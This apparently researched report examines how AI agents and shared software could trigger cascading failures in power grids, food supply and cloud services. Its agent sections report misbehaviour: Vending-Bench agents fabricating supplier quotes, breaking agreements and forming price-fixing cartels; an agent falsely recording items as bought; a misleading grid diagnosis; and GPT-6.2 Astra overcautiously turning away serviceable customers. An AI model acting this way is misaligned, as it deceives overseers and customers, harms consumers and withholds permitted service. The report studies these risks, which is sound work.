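A power-flow calculation finds the voltages at which the power entering each point of a grid equals the power leaving it. A program called a solver starts with a guess and corrects it. For example, a single line might carry 200 × sin θ megawatts (MW), where θ is how far the alternating voltage at one end lags behind the voltage at the other end. To find the θ that delivers 100 MW, the solver might start at zero, where no power flows and each extra radian would add 200 MW. It therefore tries 0.5 radians and gets 95.9 MW. Each extra radian would now add only about 175.5 MW, so the solver adds 0.0234 radians and gets 99.97 MW. A real calculation solves such equations for every point in the grid at once.

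Language models are bad at calculating how much power flows through each line of a grid. When GPT-5.5 did the calculation itself, its average error was about 3 MW per line on a grid with 14 points and 99 MW per line on one with 118. With access to a solver, its error was below 0.003 MW.

However, the solver cannot check the agent's explanation. GridDebugAgent reported that losing the line had caused the high voltages. Another example in the tutorial, apparently on the same grid, shows exactly the same voltages at those two points with every line connected. The repair worked, but the diagnosis was probably wrong, and operators might rely on such a diagnosis when deciding whether to approve a repair.

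### How well it did in tests

Rojas and colleagues tested GridDebugAgent on three standard test grids, with 13 scenarios for each. Most scenarios involved a fault, such as a lost line or an overload, but one scenario per grid left the network unaltered. They also tested the language model alone, with no simulator and only one attempt at each repair. A repair counted as complete if the solver found no violations afterward.

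| Test grid | Agent's complete repairs | Model alone | Violations before and after the agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 8 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 48, then 8 |
| 30 points | 6 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 128, then 67 |
| 57 points | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 321, then 162 |

The agent failed to complete the repair in 22 of the 39 scenarios, or 56%. It ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so an agent using a newer model would probably do better. The researchers also limited it to 50 rounds, which was too few for some problems on larger grids. But their score counted only violations, so an agent that fixed an overload by cutting off customers could have received full marks.

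The test grids are also far simpler than real ones. The 14-point grid represents part of the American Midwest's network in 1962, while engineers model today's eastern North American grid with tens of thousands of points. The simulated data were complete and correct. The solver assumes that the grid is in a steady state, so it can't show power swings or a voltage rise that lasts a few seconds, like those in Spain in 2025.

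### How stale data could lead to an overload

An agent could contribute to a blackout even if its solver made no mistakes. In the earlier example, a city needs 180 MW from three lines that can each carry 100 MW. One line has tripped, but the agent's data feed has frozen and still shows it in service. A repair crew asks to switch off a second line. The solver calculates that the other two would carry 90 MW each, so the agent recommends going ahead. A busy operator approves, and the only remaining line has to carry 180 MW. It trips, and the city loses power.

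| Step | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| Operators have outdated information | Yes, in 2003 FirstEnergy did not know it had lost a line |
| An agent proposes switching off a line | Agents have switched lines in simulations, with correct data |
| The solver finds the proposal safe | Assumed, but it follows from the outdated data |
| An operator approves too quickly | Assumed here, though doctors often override software warnings |
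| The remaining line overloads and trips | Yes, in past blackouts that did not involve AI agents |

No known incident combines all five steps. Operators would also have a chance to catch the error, because the two working lines would already carry 90 MW each, while the agent's data would show 60. Control rooms use software called a state estimator to find such conflicts between readings. MISO's monitoring tool, which was out of service before the 2003 blackout, was a state estimator. An agent could make the same comparison before every proposal, as long as at least some of its readings were fresh.

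### Data centres that disconnect together

Machines that respond in similar ways at the same time can endanger a grid, even when each response is a sensible way to protect the individual machine. The clearest evidence comes from northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres.

On July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line led to the sudden loss of about 1,500 MW of demand. The *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for grids in the US and much of Canada, found that all of the lost demand came from data centres that had switched themselves to backup power. Grid operators had not expected this.

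When a large amount of electricity demand is suddenly lost, both frequency and voltage on the grid rise. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, but not of so much demand, according to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*.

Part of the explanation is the approach to protection that Bauer's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025), a set of NERC slides, calls "3 strikes you're out". The equipment tolerates one or two voltage dips but switches to backup power if they continue. Automatic switches on the grid can cause such a series of dips. After a fault, they reconnect the line in case the problem was brief, such as a lightning strike. If the fault is still there, each attempt causes another dip.

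A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when a wire pulled free on another line in northern Virginia, apparently because incorrectly tightened bolts had made a connection overheat. The times below come from Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), which includes preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion.

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again |
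| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | Two more attempts to reconnect it fail |
| 7:56:33 | Data centres stop drawing 2,970 MW |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Two final attempts fail |
| 7:57:40 | Data centres stop drawing another 1,099 MW |
| 7:57:40 to 7:59:55 | Automatic equipment and operators act to lower the voltage |

PJM put the total loss at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of demand on its grid and more than a fifth of demand in Dominion's area. The frequency reached 60.092 cycles per second, but the grid remained stable. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to grid power within half an hour.

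PJM attributes the second drop to high voltage caused by the first, which would make it a cascade like the one in Spain. But the second drop in Virginia also followed two more failed reconnections, so the original fault may have caused both. The timings also conflict, since PJM's own readings show that almost the entire loss had occurred by 7:56:45.

Dominion found that the line's protection had worked as designed. The data centres also followed rules that made sense for each owner. According to a commentary in POWER Magazine, switching to batteries costs an owner nothing, while a server failure is very expensive. Developers copied the same designs from site to site. These controls were simple automatic rules, not AI agents, but agents that shared a model or its settings could cause the same kind of common-mode failure.

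Germany fixed a similar weakness before it caused a blackout. Its rules had required rooftop solar systems to switch off if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 cycles per second. As solar power grew, they came to supply far more power than continental Europe's shared reserve could replace. A 2012 law led to new settings for more than 300,000 of these systems.

### What NERC has required

NERC (2026) noted that planning studies had not predicted the losses of data-centre demand. NERC first recommended better practices in September 2025, and the replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures. On May 4, 2026, it issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026).

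The alert listed seven "essential actions", such as collecting better data on how data centres respond to disturbances. Grid companies had to answer 33 questions by August 3 but faced no penalty for not taking the actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says the issue is urgent because data centres can drop their demand within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

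On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write mandatory standards. The first set passed its final industry ballot in October. It would apply to computing sites that use at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November, as Patel reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

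PJM said in August that NERC's first standards would not specify how large a voltage or frequency disturbance data centres must tolerate without disconnecting. It expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027. Until then, the national standards will help planners predict how data centres behave but will not directly stop them from disconnecting together. Texas regulators adopted their own rules in July 2026 to prevent cascading outages, according to Webb's *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (2026).

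### Batteries and chargers that follow one price

A shared price could also make many machines act at the same time. Rojas and colleagues tested an agent that scheduled electric-car charging at a site limited to 50 kilowatts. Electricity cost 45 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 9 p.m. and 12 cents at other times. The agent used a solver and matched the best possible schedule on all 20 test days.

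Every hour after 9 p.m. was equally cheap, so the choice among those hours was arbitrary. If the same software started charging at 9 p.m. at 10,000 such sites, demand could rise by 500 MW almost at once, even though every site would still be within its own limit.

Since 2022, Britain has required new home chargers to be able to delay their response to such a signal by a random time of up to ten minutes. In this example, a ten-minute spread would turn the sudden jump into a rise of about 50 MW per minute, which power stations could follow more easily. But demand would still be 500 MW higher at the end. Spreading the charging over several hours would also lower the peak.

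Batteries could overshoot in a similar way. Suppose a grid is 1,000 MW short of power and the price jumps. If home batteries with a combined output of 2,000 MW all respond, they turn the shortage into an equally large surplus. The price falls, they all stop, and the shortage returns. Large batteries that bid in a market are less likely to do this, because the market operator accepts only as much power as it needs. The risk is greater with devices that respond to the price without notifying the operator in advance.

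Darius and colleagues also describe two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, bidding agents keep electricity prices high without an explicit agreement. In the second, different kinds of agents interact in ways that make prices swing chaotically, which suggests that a variety of agents would not guarantee a stable market. No known blackout has started because chargers, batteries or bidding agents followed the same price. The closest real evidence is that Europe's grid frequency tends to shift slightly on the hour, when many power stations change their output for a new trading period.

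### Earlier warnings and physical dangers

AI could also make blackouts rarer. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024) expects that machine learning could become a tool that utility operators trust, and *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* discusses how it could improve reliability.

In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's alarms stalled almost two hours before the cascade became uncontrollable. An assistant that noticed the silent alarms and compared them with the live line data could have warned the operators during that time, without any operational access. A much simpler program could have done this too. AI would add more if it could also connect the data with a neighbouring company's phone call about a tripped line.

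AI would have had less time to help during Spain's 2025 blackout. The charging agent that Rojas and colleagues tested took about 30 seconds to produce a schedule, slightly longer than the cascade in Spain lasted. An agent might have been more useful earlier that morning, by recommending which equipment to connect, or afterwards, by simulating ways to restart regions. Nobody appears to have shown that a language-model agent can speed up restoration after a major blackout.

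So far, sabotage and ageing equipment have done far more damage to power supplies than AI agents have. In December 2022, gunfire damaged two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 homes and businesses lost power, some of them for days. In March 2025, a transformer fire in west London closed Heathrow Airport for most of a day. Investigators found that moisture had probably caused the failure, and that tests in 2018 had detected high moisture levels.

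Recovery can take much longer if an agent's error damages equipment. Operators may be able to restore power within hours if an agent switches off the wrong line without damaging equipment, but replacing a large transformer can take more than a year.

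## Automated ordering and distribution of food

Unlike electricity, food can sit in a warehouse, a shop or a kitchen cupboard, so people have much more time to correct a mistake. The delay can also make the mistake harder to notice, because a wrong order sets off no alarm and may not empty a shelf until days later.

### From the farm to the shelf

Software already makes many of the routine decisions that bring a carton of fresh milk to a shop.

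| Stage | What software commonly decides | Who might notice a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Farm | Which farms a tanker visits, and in what order | The farmer, whose milk tank fills up |
| Dairy | How much milk to bottle each day | The dairy's planners |
| Supermarket head office | How much each shop will sell and should receive | Store managers |
| Warehouse | Which crates workers or robots pick | Staff who load the trucks |
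| Road | Each truck's route | The driver |
| Shop | Prices, including discounts on milk close to its expiry date | Staff and customers |

A mistake in ordering can do the most damage because every later stage is based on the order. A typical ordering program forecasts sales, adds some spare stock and subtracts what the shop already has. If a shop expects to sell 60 cartons tomorrow, wants 20 spare and has 15 left, the program orders 65.

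Suppose staff threw away 30 spoiled cartons without recording it, so the program counts 45 cartons instead of 15. It orders only 35, and the shop sells out after 50. If the program then uses 50 as its new forecast, it orders 40 the next night and 30 the night after. Within a week it stops ordering milk, while its records still show 30 cartons in stock. Better programs allow for days when a product sold out, and anyone in the shop can see that the shelf is empty.

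Programs like this often send routine orders without a person approving each one, but they follow fixed procedures and are not AI agents. Walmart has used a chatbot since 2021 to negotiate terms with some suppliers, within limits its buyers set. No large food retailer or wholesaler appears to have said publicly that it lets a language-model agent order or price food without limits or approval. The documented cases from 2025 and 2026 are experiments in very small shops.

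Company accounts give a rough idea of how long stocks would last. United Natural Foods, a large US grocery wholesaler, held about $2.2 billion of stock in August 2024 and had spent about $26.8 billion on goods in the previous year, so it had roughly 30 days' supply. By the same measure, Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, holds a little over two weeks' supply. These averages include tinned food and shampoo, but stocks of milk or salad last only a few days.

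A few companies handle much of the food supply. The White House said in 2022 that the four largest US processors for each meat controlled 85% of the beef market, about 70% of the pork market and 54% of the poultry market. In Britain, four supermarket chains sell about two-thirds of all groceries, according to the market research firm Kantar.

### The attack on United Natural Foods

United Natural Foods delivers to about 30,000 locations and is the main supplier of the supermarket chain Whole Foods. On June 5, 2025, it noticed an intruder in its computer systems. It did not have enough information to decide on a shutdown until late the next day, according to iTiger's *How a cyberattack and job cuts did nearly $300 million in damage*. It then shut down its entire network, CyberScoop reports, and paused deliveries to Whole Foods.

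The company therefore stopped much of the food by shutting down its network, although leaving the network running might have been worse. A wholesaler whose ordering agent had gone wrong would face a similar choice, because switching off the agent would also stop the correct orders.

Photographs show empty shelves at Whole Foods stores in New York on June 10 and near San Francisco the next day. United Natural Foods switched to processing orders by hand, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but could not handle its normal volume that way. The Record's *United Natural Foods says week-long cyber incident will impact quarterly income* describes the worst disruption as lasting a week. On June 26, three weeks after the intrusion, the company told regulators it had restored its core systems.

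United Natural Foods estimated that the attack cost it $350 million to $400 million in sales and $50 million to $60 million in net income, according to SecurityWeek's *United Natural Foods Projects Up to $400M Sales Hit From June Cyberattack*. It expected insurance to cover most of the loss. Its sales for that quarter were $7.7 billion, according to Grocery Dive's *UNFI reports solid results as it recovers from cyberattack*, so it lost only about four days' worth. Manual orders and a quick recovery probably saved much of the remaining sales.

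Shoppers could buy a different product or go to another supermarket. Whole Foods has other suppliers and its own distribution centres, and some smaller food shops bought more from local producers. Shops that relied on United Natural Foods for most of their stock had fewer options.

Hackers attacked the Co-op, a British grocery chain, in April 2025. The attack caused payment problems and cost the company £206 million in sales, according to Co-op News' *Co-op Group says cyber attack cost £206m in lost sales*. Some products were scarce for several weeks, although the company had divided its network into separate parts and so kept out ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays (ThaiCERT's *Cyberattack on Co-op Causes Over $275 Million in Losses* (2025)). The Co-op gave priority to shops in remote places, including Scottish islands where residents have few other places to buy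 food. Its food business took £3.62 billion in the half-year that included the attack, according to Asian Trader's *Cyber attack knocks £206m off Co-op’s half-year sales, but retailer holds firm*. If all of the lost sales were food, they amounted to about ten days' worth.

Both were attacks on ordinary business software. They are good evidence that food distribution depends on computers, but not that AI agents misbehave.

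### Agents that run shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company let its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

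The agent tracked stock and reordered items that were running low. It lost money mainly because of its pricing. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discounts to anyone who argued, and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

Newer Claude models did much better in the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) and rarely had a week with a loss. One of the most useful changes was to make the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. A person still had to approve its purchases. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, but it ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. The manager approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused.

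In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent that used Google's Gemini. On some days the agent bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Andon Labs suspected that the agent's earlier orders no longer fit in the limited amount of text it could process at once.

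The staff could see these mistakes because they received the goods. When the agent bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, the staff told it they couldn't cook them (Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The café was still losing money in November. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and running the agent often cost at least as much as customers spent (Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

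Another Andon Labs agent bought supplies for a conference in June 2026. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it recorded some items as bought when they were not, then ordered everything the night before the event (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The supplies arrived just in time. The milk example also involved false records, but here the agent created them itself.

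The newest models still have these problems. In a test that Andon Labs published on December 5, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five small online businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money by the end, $2,742 in total. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least because it spent little and sold nothing. It interpreted a rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away customers it could have served. Many human founders would also lose money in their first three days, and none of these businesses involved keeping a food shop stocked.

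### A simulated year of vending machines

Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. The second version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism.

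Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, nearly eight times as much. The figure does not come from a test with people. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was more positive about the real machine in Anthropic's office. He told Lichtenberg, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Running an office machine involves fewer suppliers and some very forgiving customers.

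In another version of the test, agents compete and can email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, the most of the three models tested, but broke 11 agreements with competitors (Vending Times, 2026). It also made up competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers, and refunded customers a total of only $8.54 across six runs (TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*). In other business simulations, the earlier Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs (Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*).

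If agents behaved like this in real supermarkets, food could become unaffordable for some people while the shelves stayed full. Staff who watch for empty shelves would not notice the problem.

### Agents in the beer game

A shop's orders also affect its suppliers. Business schools have long taught this with the beer game, in which four players act as a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player orders from the next one up the chain. Only the shop sees what customers buy, and deliveries typically take two weeks. The players pay for stock they hold and orders they cannot yet fill. People usually produce a strong bullwhip effect, partly because they forget about goods already on the way.

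In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play all four roles. Customers bought four units a week at first and eight from the fifth week. The researchers ran each arrangement 30 times, and each run lasted 25 simulated weeks.

| Who places the orders | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of average cost |
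|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | About 1,240 | About 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after special training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

GPT-5 mini's average cost was 33% lower than that of student teams, and Qwen-3 4B's was 77% lower. The two percentages imply different student averages, about 5,900 and 6,900, but the agents clearly did better. Human teams are a low standard to beat, though, since the management scientist John Sterman found in 1989 that their costs were about ten times those of a good ordering rule. All the models in the table date from 2025, so current ones might do even better.

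The agents' orders varied from one game to the next, even though customers bought the same amounts in each game. The variation was small at the shop and much larger at the distributor and the factory. It grew as a game went on, and it remained even when customers bought exactly four units every week.

Agents in real supply chains could create a disturbance as well as amplify one. In the simple bullwhip example, if the shop's agent orders one extra case for no good reason and every supplier restores two weeks' stock at once, the wholesaler orders three extra cases, the distributor orders nine, and the factory makes 27.

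Asking the model 100 times and using its most common answer did not make the orders steadier. Long and colleagues conclude that the model lacked a sound ordering method, so it kept making the same mistakes. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), another study that uses language models in the beer game, attributes part of the bullwhip effect to friction between players who think ahead to different degrees.

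A spending cap helped because it stopped an agent that had run out of stock from placing an enormous order. It cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22%, although another part of the paper gives the saving as only 3%. The right cap is hard to choose when demand is uncertain, because a cap that prevents excessive orders may also block necessary ones.

Training the agents on the costs of the whole chain worked best. When the researchers trained each agent only on its own firm's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Real shops, wholesalers and factories are usually separate companies that do not show one another their costs, so they may find it much easier to train each agent on its own firm's costs. Sharing data that is less sensitive than costs can also help. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week cut costs by between 7% and 38%, depending on the model.

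### How a shared ordering error could spread

A mistake would be most worrying if many shops made it on the same day. For example, a faulty update could cause an ordering program to buy only half the milk its shops need, and their customers would then look for the rest elsewhere.

| Affected shops' share of the market | Extra milk that other shops would have to sell |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 21% |
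| 50% | 50% |

The shop in the milk example stocks a third more than it expects to sell, so shops like it could meet the extra demand for a day in the first two cases but not the third. Panic buying could empty their shelves sooner. The disruption would begin as a common-mode failure among the affected shops and become a cascade when their customers emptied other shops.

But the dairy would be left with unsold milk, and it would probably phone its customers if several large orders halved overnight. Store managers would see gaps on the shelves by the afternoon and could order more if head office let them override the program. Most products would probably be back in stock within a few days. Recovery would take longer if the fault also stopped warehouses from finding and loading goods, as happened at United Natural Foods.

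Retailers share software. In November 2024, a ransomware attack on Blue Yonder, which sells supply-chain software to many large companies, disrupted fresh-food deliveries at the British supermarket chain Morrisons. It also forced Starbucks managers in North America to track staff hours by hand. A cloud outage could similarly affect several retailers at once.

Backup suppliers help only if they can take on extra orders. A wholesaler with room for 5% more deliveries cannot replace a competitor of the same size, and it will probably serve its existing customers first. A backup wholesaler is also little help if it uses the same faulty program as the one it is meant to replace.

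A large supermarket sells about 30,000 products, so ordering by hand is slow. At ten seconds per product, one person would need 83 hours. A more practical fallback is to repeat last week's order automatically and have staff correct the fresh food, because mistakes there matter soonest. The company would have to keep a copy of last week's orders outside the system that failed. A separate program could also hold any order that differs greatly from last week's until a person has checked it. This check would have caught the halved milk orders, but it would have missed the slow decline in the milk example unless it compared orders over a longer period.

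No published experiment has tested an ordering error across a real food system. On the available evidence, a bad update could plausibly leave several chains short of fresh food for days. A long national shortage would require a larger failure, such as one that also stopped warehouses or payments and lasted longer than food stocks.

### Why short failures can still do harm

A three-day delay hardly matters for rice but can ruin strawberries or fresh fish. Farmers also cannot pause production, as the meat-plant closures of 2020 showed. Cows, for example, need milking every day. A short failure can therefore destroy food at one end of the supply chain while shops at the other end run out.

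Ordering too much also causes problems. Extra yoghurt takes up refrigerated truck space that other food may need, and the shop may have to throw the yoghurt away a week later. The café in Stockholm could store its surplus napkins, but its surplus bread would go stale.

Poor households have the least food and money in reserve. According to the Department of Agriculture, 13.5% of US households had trouble affording enough food at some point in 2023. A family that buys food a few days at a time cannot stock up before a shortage. It may not have a car to reach another supermarket, and if the cheapest bread has sold out, it may not be able to afford the next cheapest.

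Many of these families also depend on a single payment system. On October 12, 2013, a routine test of backup equipment at the contractor Xerox went wrong, and people in 17 US states could not use their food-benefit cards normally for much of the day. Shops could still accept the cards under an emergency procedure that limited spending. Two Walmart stores in Louisiana let customers buy without the limit, and shoppers emptied many of the shelves within hours.

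## The Amazon cloud failure of 2025 and the outages of November 2026

In 2013, food-benefit cards stopped working in 17 states on the same day because all 17 relied on one contractor. Many banks, shops and government offices now also share suppliers, renting computers and databases from the same few cloud providers and running the same operating systems and security software. A fault at one supplier can therefore cause a common-mode failure, in which services that customers see as unrelated fail together.

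On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, disrupted banks, shops and public services in several countries. In November 2026, Microsoft, three large US banks, the US air-traffic system and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages within about a week. There is no public evidence that an AI agent caused any of these failures. But AI may have contributed to some of the November outages by finding security flaws faster than people could safely fix them.

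### How two updates emptied an address record

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the 2025 failure to DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services depend on. To reach DynamoDB, a program first looks up the database's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. AWS updates these records automatically because it often adds machines and existing ones break.

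Two kinds of program share the work. The Planner regularly draws up a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect from separate locations, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Late on October 19, Pacific time, two of the copies collided in northern Virginia:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but then took unusually long to apply it.
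2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main record and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat its check, which was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor finished its work and deleted plans much older than its own. One of these was the plan now in force, so the record lost all its addresses.

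The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. The fault was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on the order in which processes finished. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a transcript of a later talk by an Amazon engineer, describes a race between three Enactors rather than two.

Neither Enactor broke down, but the slow one relied on a check that had since gone out of date, like the grid agent with the frozen data feed in the example above. Running extra copies of the Enactor protected AWS against a broken machine, but it also made the collision possible.

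### Why recovery took so long

Engineers identified the problem within an hour and restored the record in less than three, but AWS did not consider the disruption over until almost 12 hours later.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the cause |
| 2:25 a.m. | They restore the record |
| 4:14 a.m. | They start restarting the system that manages AWS's servers |
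| 5:28 a.m. | That system is in contact with all its servers again |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off an automatic process that was removing working capacity |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers can start new rented computers normally |
| 2:20 p.m. | The last of the main services recovers |

The longest delays came from EC2, the service that rents out computers. Its management system keeps a "lease" on each physical server, which it renews every few minutes using DynamoDB. Computers that customers had already rented kept running during the outage, but the leases gradually expired, and AWS could not start new computers on a server whose lease had expired. When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew so many leases at once that it became stuck.

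To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the system can process 100 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. If 400 servers need leases at once, the last waits four minutes and they all succeed. If 5,000 need them, the first 500 succeed, but every later request expires before the system reaches it. Each replacement request joins the back of the queue and expires too. The system is fully busy but makes no progress, even though the original fault is gone.

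AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which emptied the queues. New computers could then start, but a backlog of network settings left many without a working connection.

This disrupted the load balancers, which spread traffic among machines and stop using any that fail a health check. Some healthy machines failed the check because their network settings had not arrived. The load balancers removed them, restored them when the next check succeeded, and then removed them again. The repeated switching overloaded the health-check system, which triggered an automatic response that removed more capacity. Power plants in Spain had similarly made the 2025 blackout worse by disconnecting to avoid damage. At AWS, the errors stopped when engineers turned off the automatic response.

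The failure was therefore a cascade inside AWS, but mostly a common-mode failure for its customers. AWS afterwards turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It also promised to limit how quickly a load balancer can remove capacity, and to add tests of recovery.

### Who lost service

The outage began at 7:48 a.m. British time. In Britain, customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble using their accounts online, and the website of the tax authority, HMRC, had problems. In the US, the outage disrupted the payment app Venmo, the broker Robinhood and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It also affected Amazon's shop, McDonald's ordering app, United Airlines' app and website, Ring doorbells, and the messaging services Signal and Snapchat.

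Some customers who could not use a company's app could not reach it by phone either, because some companies run their call centres on Amazon Connect, an AWS service. Callers to companies that used it in Virginia heard busy tones, error messages or silence. A company that ran both its app and its phone line there could lose both on the same morning.

AWS customers had trouble asking for help. The support website switched to another region as designed, but a system that held account details then sent it invalid responses, which locked out legitimate users for almost three hours. AWS had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for it to return invalid responses.

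Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed. But a second region can have hidden dependencies on the first. Some customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because the service checked their user groups in Virginia.

The CrowdStrike failure of July 19, 2024, was harder to repair because the damage was on the customers' own machines. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, often again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many machines one at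 a time, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once. If it had started with 1% of the computers, the update might have crashed about 85,000 before anyone stopped it.

### The outages of November 2026

The first of the large outages between November 12 and 18, 2026, began at Microsoft on a Thursday morning in the US. The dates below come from company and news reports, and those for the banks and the NSA are less exact.

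| Date | What failed | Explanation so far |
|---|---|---|
| November 12–13 | Microsoft 365, including Outlook email and Teams, for almost 24 hours | A hidden defect from a July update |
| November 13 | The air-traffic communications network, which stopped departures across the US for about five hours | A newly installed router |
| November 16–18 | Services at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase | Hurried security fixes, according to a senator's office |
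| November 16–18 | The NSA's internal network for classified information | Hurried security fixes, according to the same office |

Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay also failed around this time. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a major system outage at United Airlines the same month.

Microsoft has given the fullest explanation. Its outage hit 74 countries, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. It began at 11:20 a.m. Eastern time and ended at 11:10 the next morning, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. In its final report on November 20, Microsoft (2026) blamed a defect in how it had set up Windows on its email gateways, the servers that connect users to their mailboxes. The defect made servers freeze under heavy load.

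That load had three ordinary causes. Planned maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from Teams had moved to the email gateways, and North American usage was at its peak. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) puts the lost capacity at 14%, which alone would raise the load on each remaining server by about 16%. When servers froze, Microsoft's system automatically sent their traffic to others. More than 80% of the affected gateways eventually failed, much as power lines trip when they take on the load of a failed line.

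Microsoft's tests had not revealed how serious the defect was. Its newer servers were more vulnerable than those in its test laboratories, as iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports.

The air-traffic failure began when a new router, a device that directs data, overwhelmed the network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has since stopped installing such routers (Richardson, 2026, *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*). The contractor L3Harris had been updating old equipment at a remote site (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) describes a flood of data from two sites. Unnamed sources in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026)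 say a network update caused a reboot and a crash. These accounts differ in detail but are compatible.

Counts of disrupted flights vary widely. On the night of the failure, Konkel reported more than 10,000 delays (*Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop*, 2026). Richardson later put cancellations alone at nearly 20,000.

### What Congress heard

The Washington Sun reported that by November 18, bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that some of the outages came from rushed patches, which are software updates that fix security flaws. AI models had found the flaws, and the banks and agencies knew that attackers had similar tools. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people familiar with the private talks, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations had installed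 more patches at once than their systems could handle.

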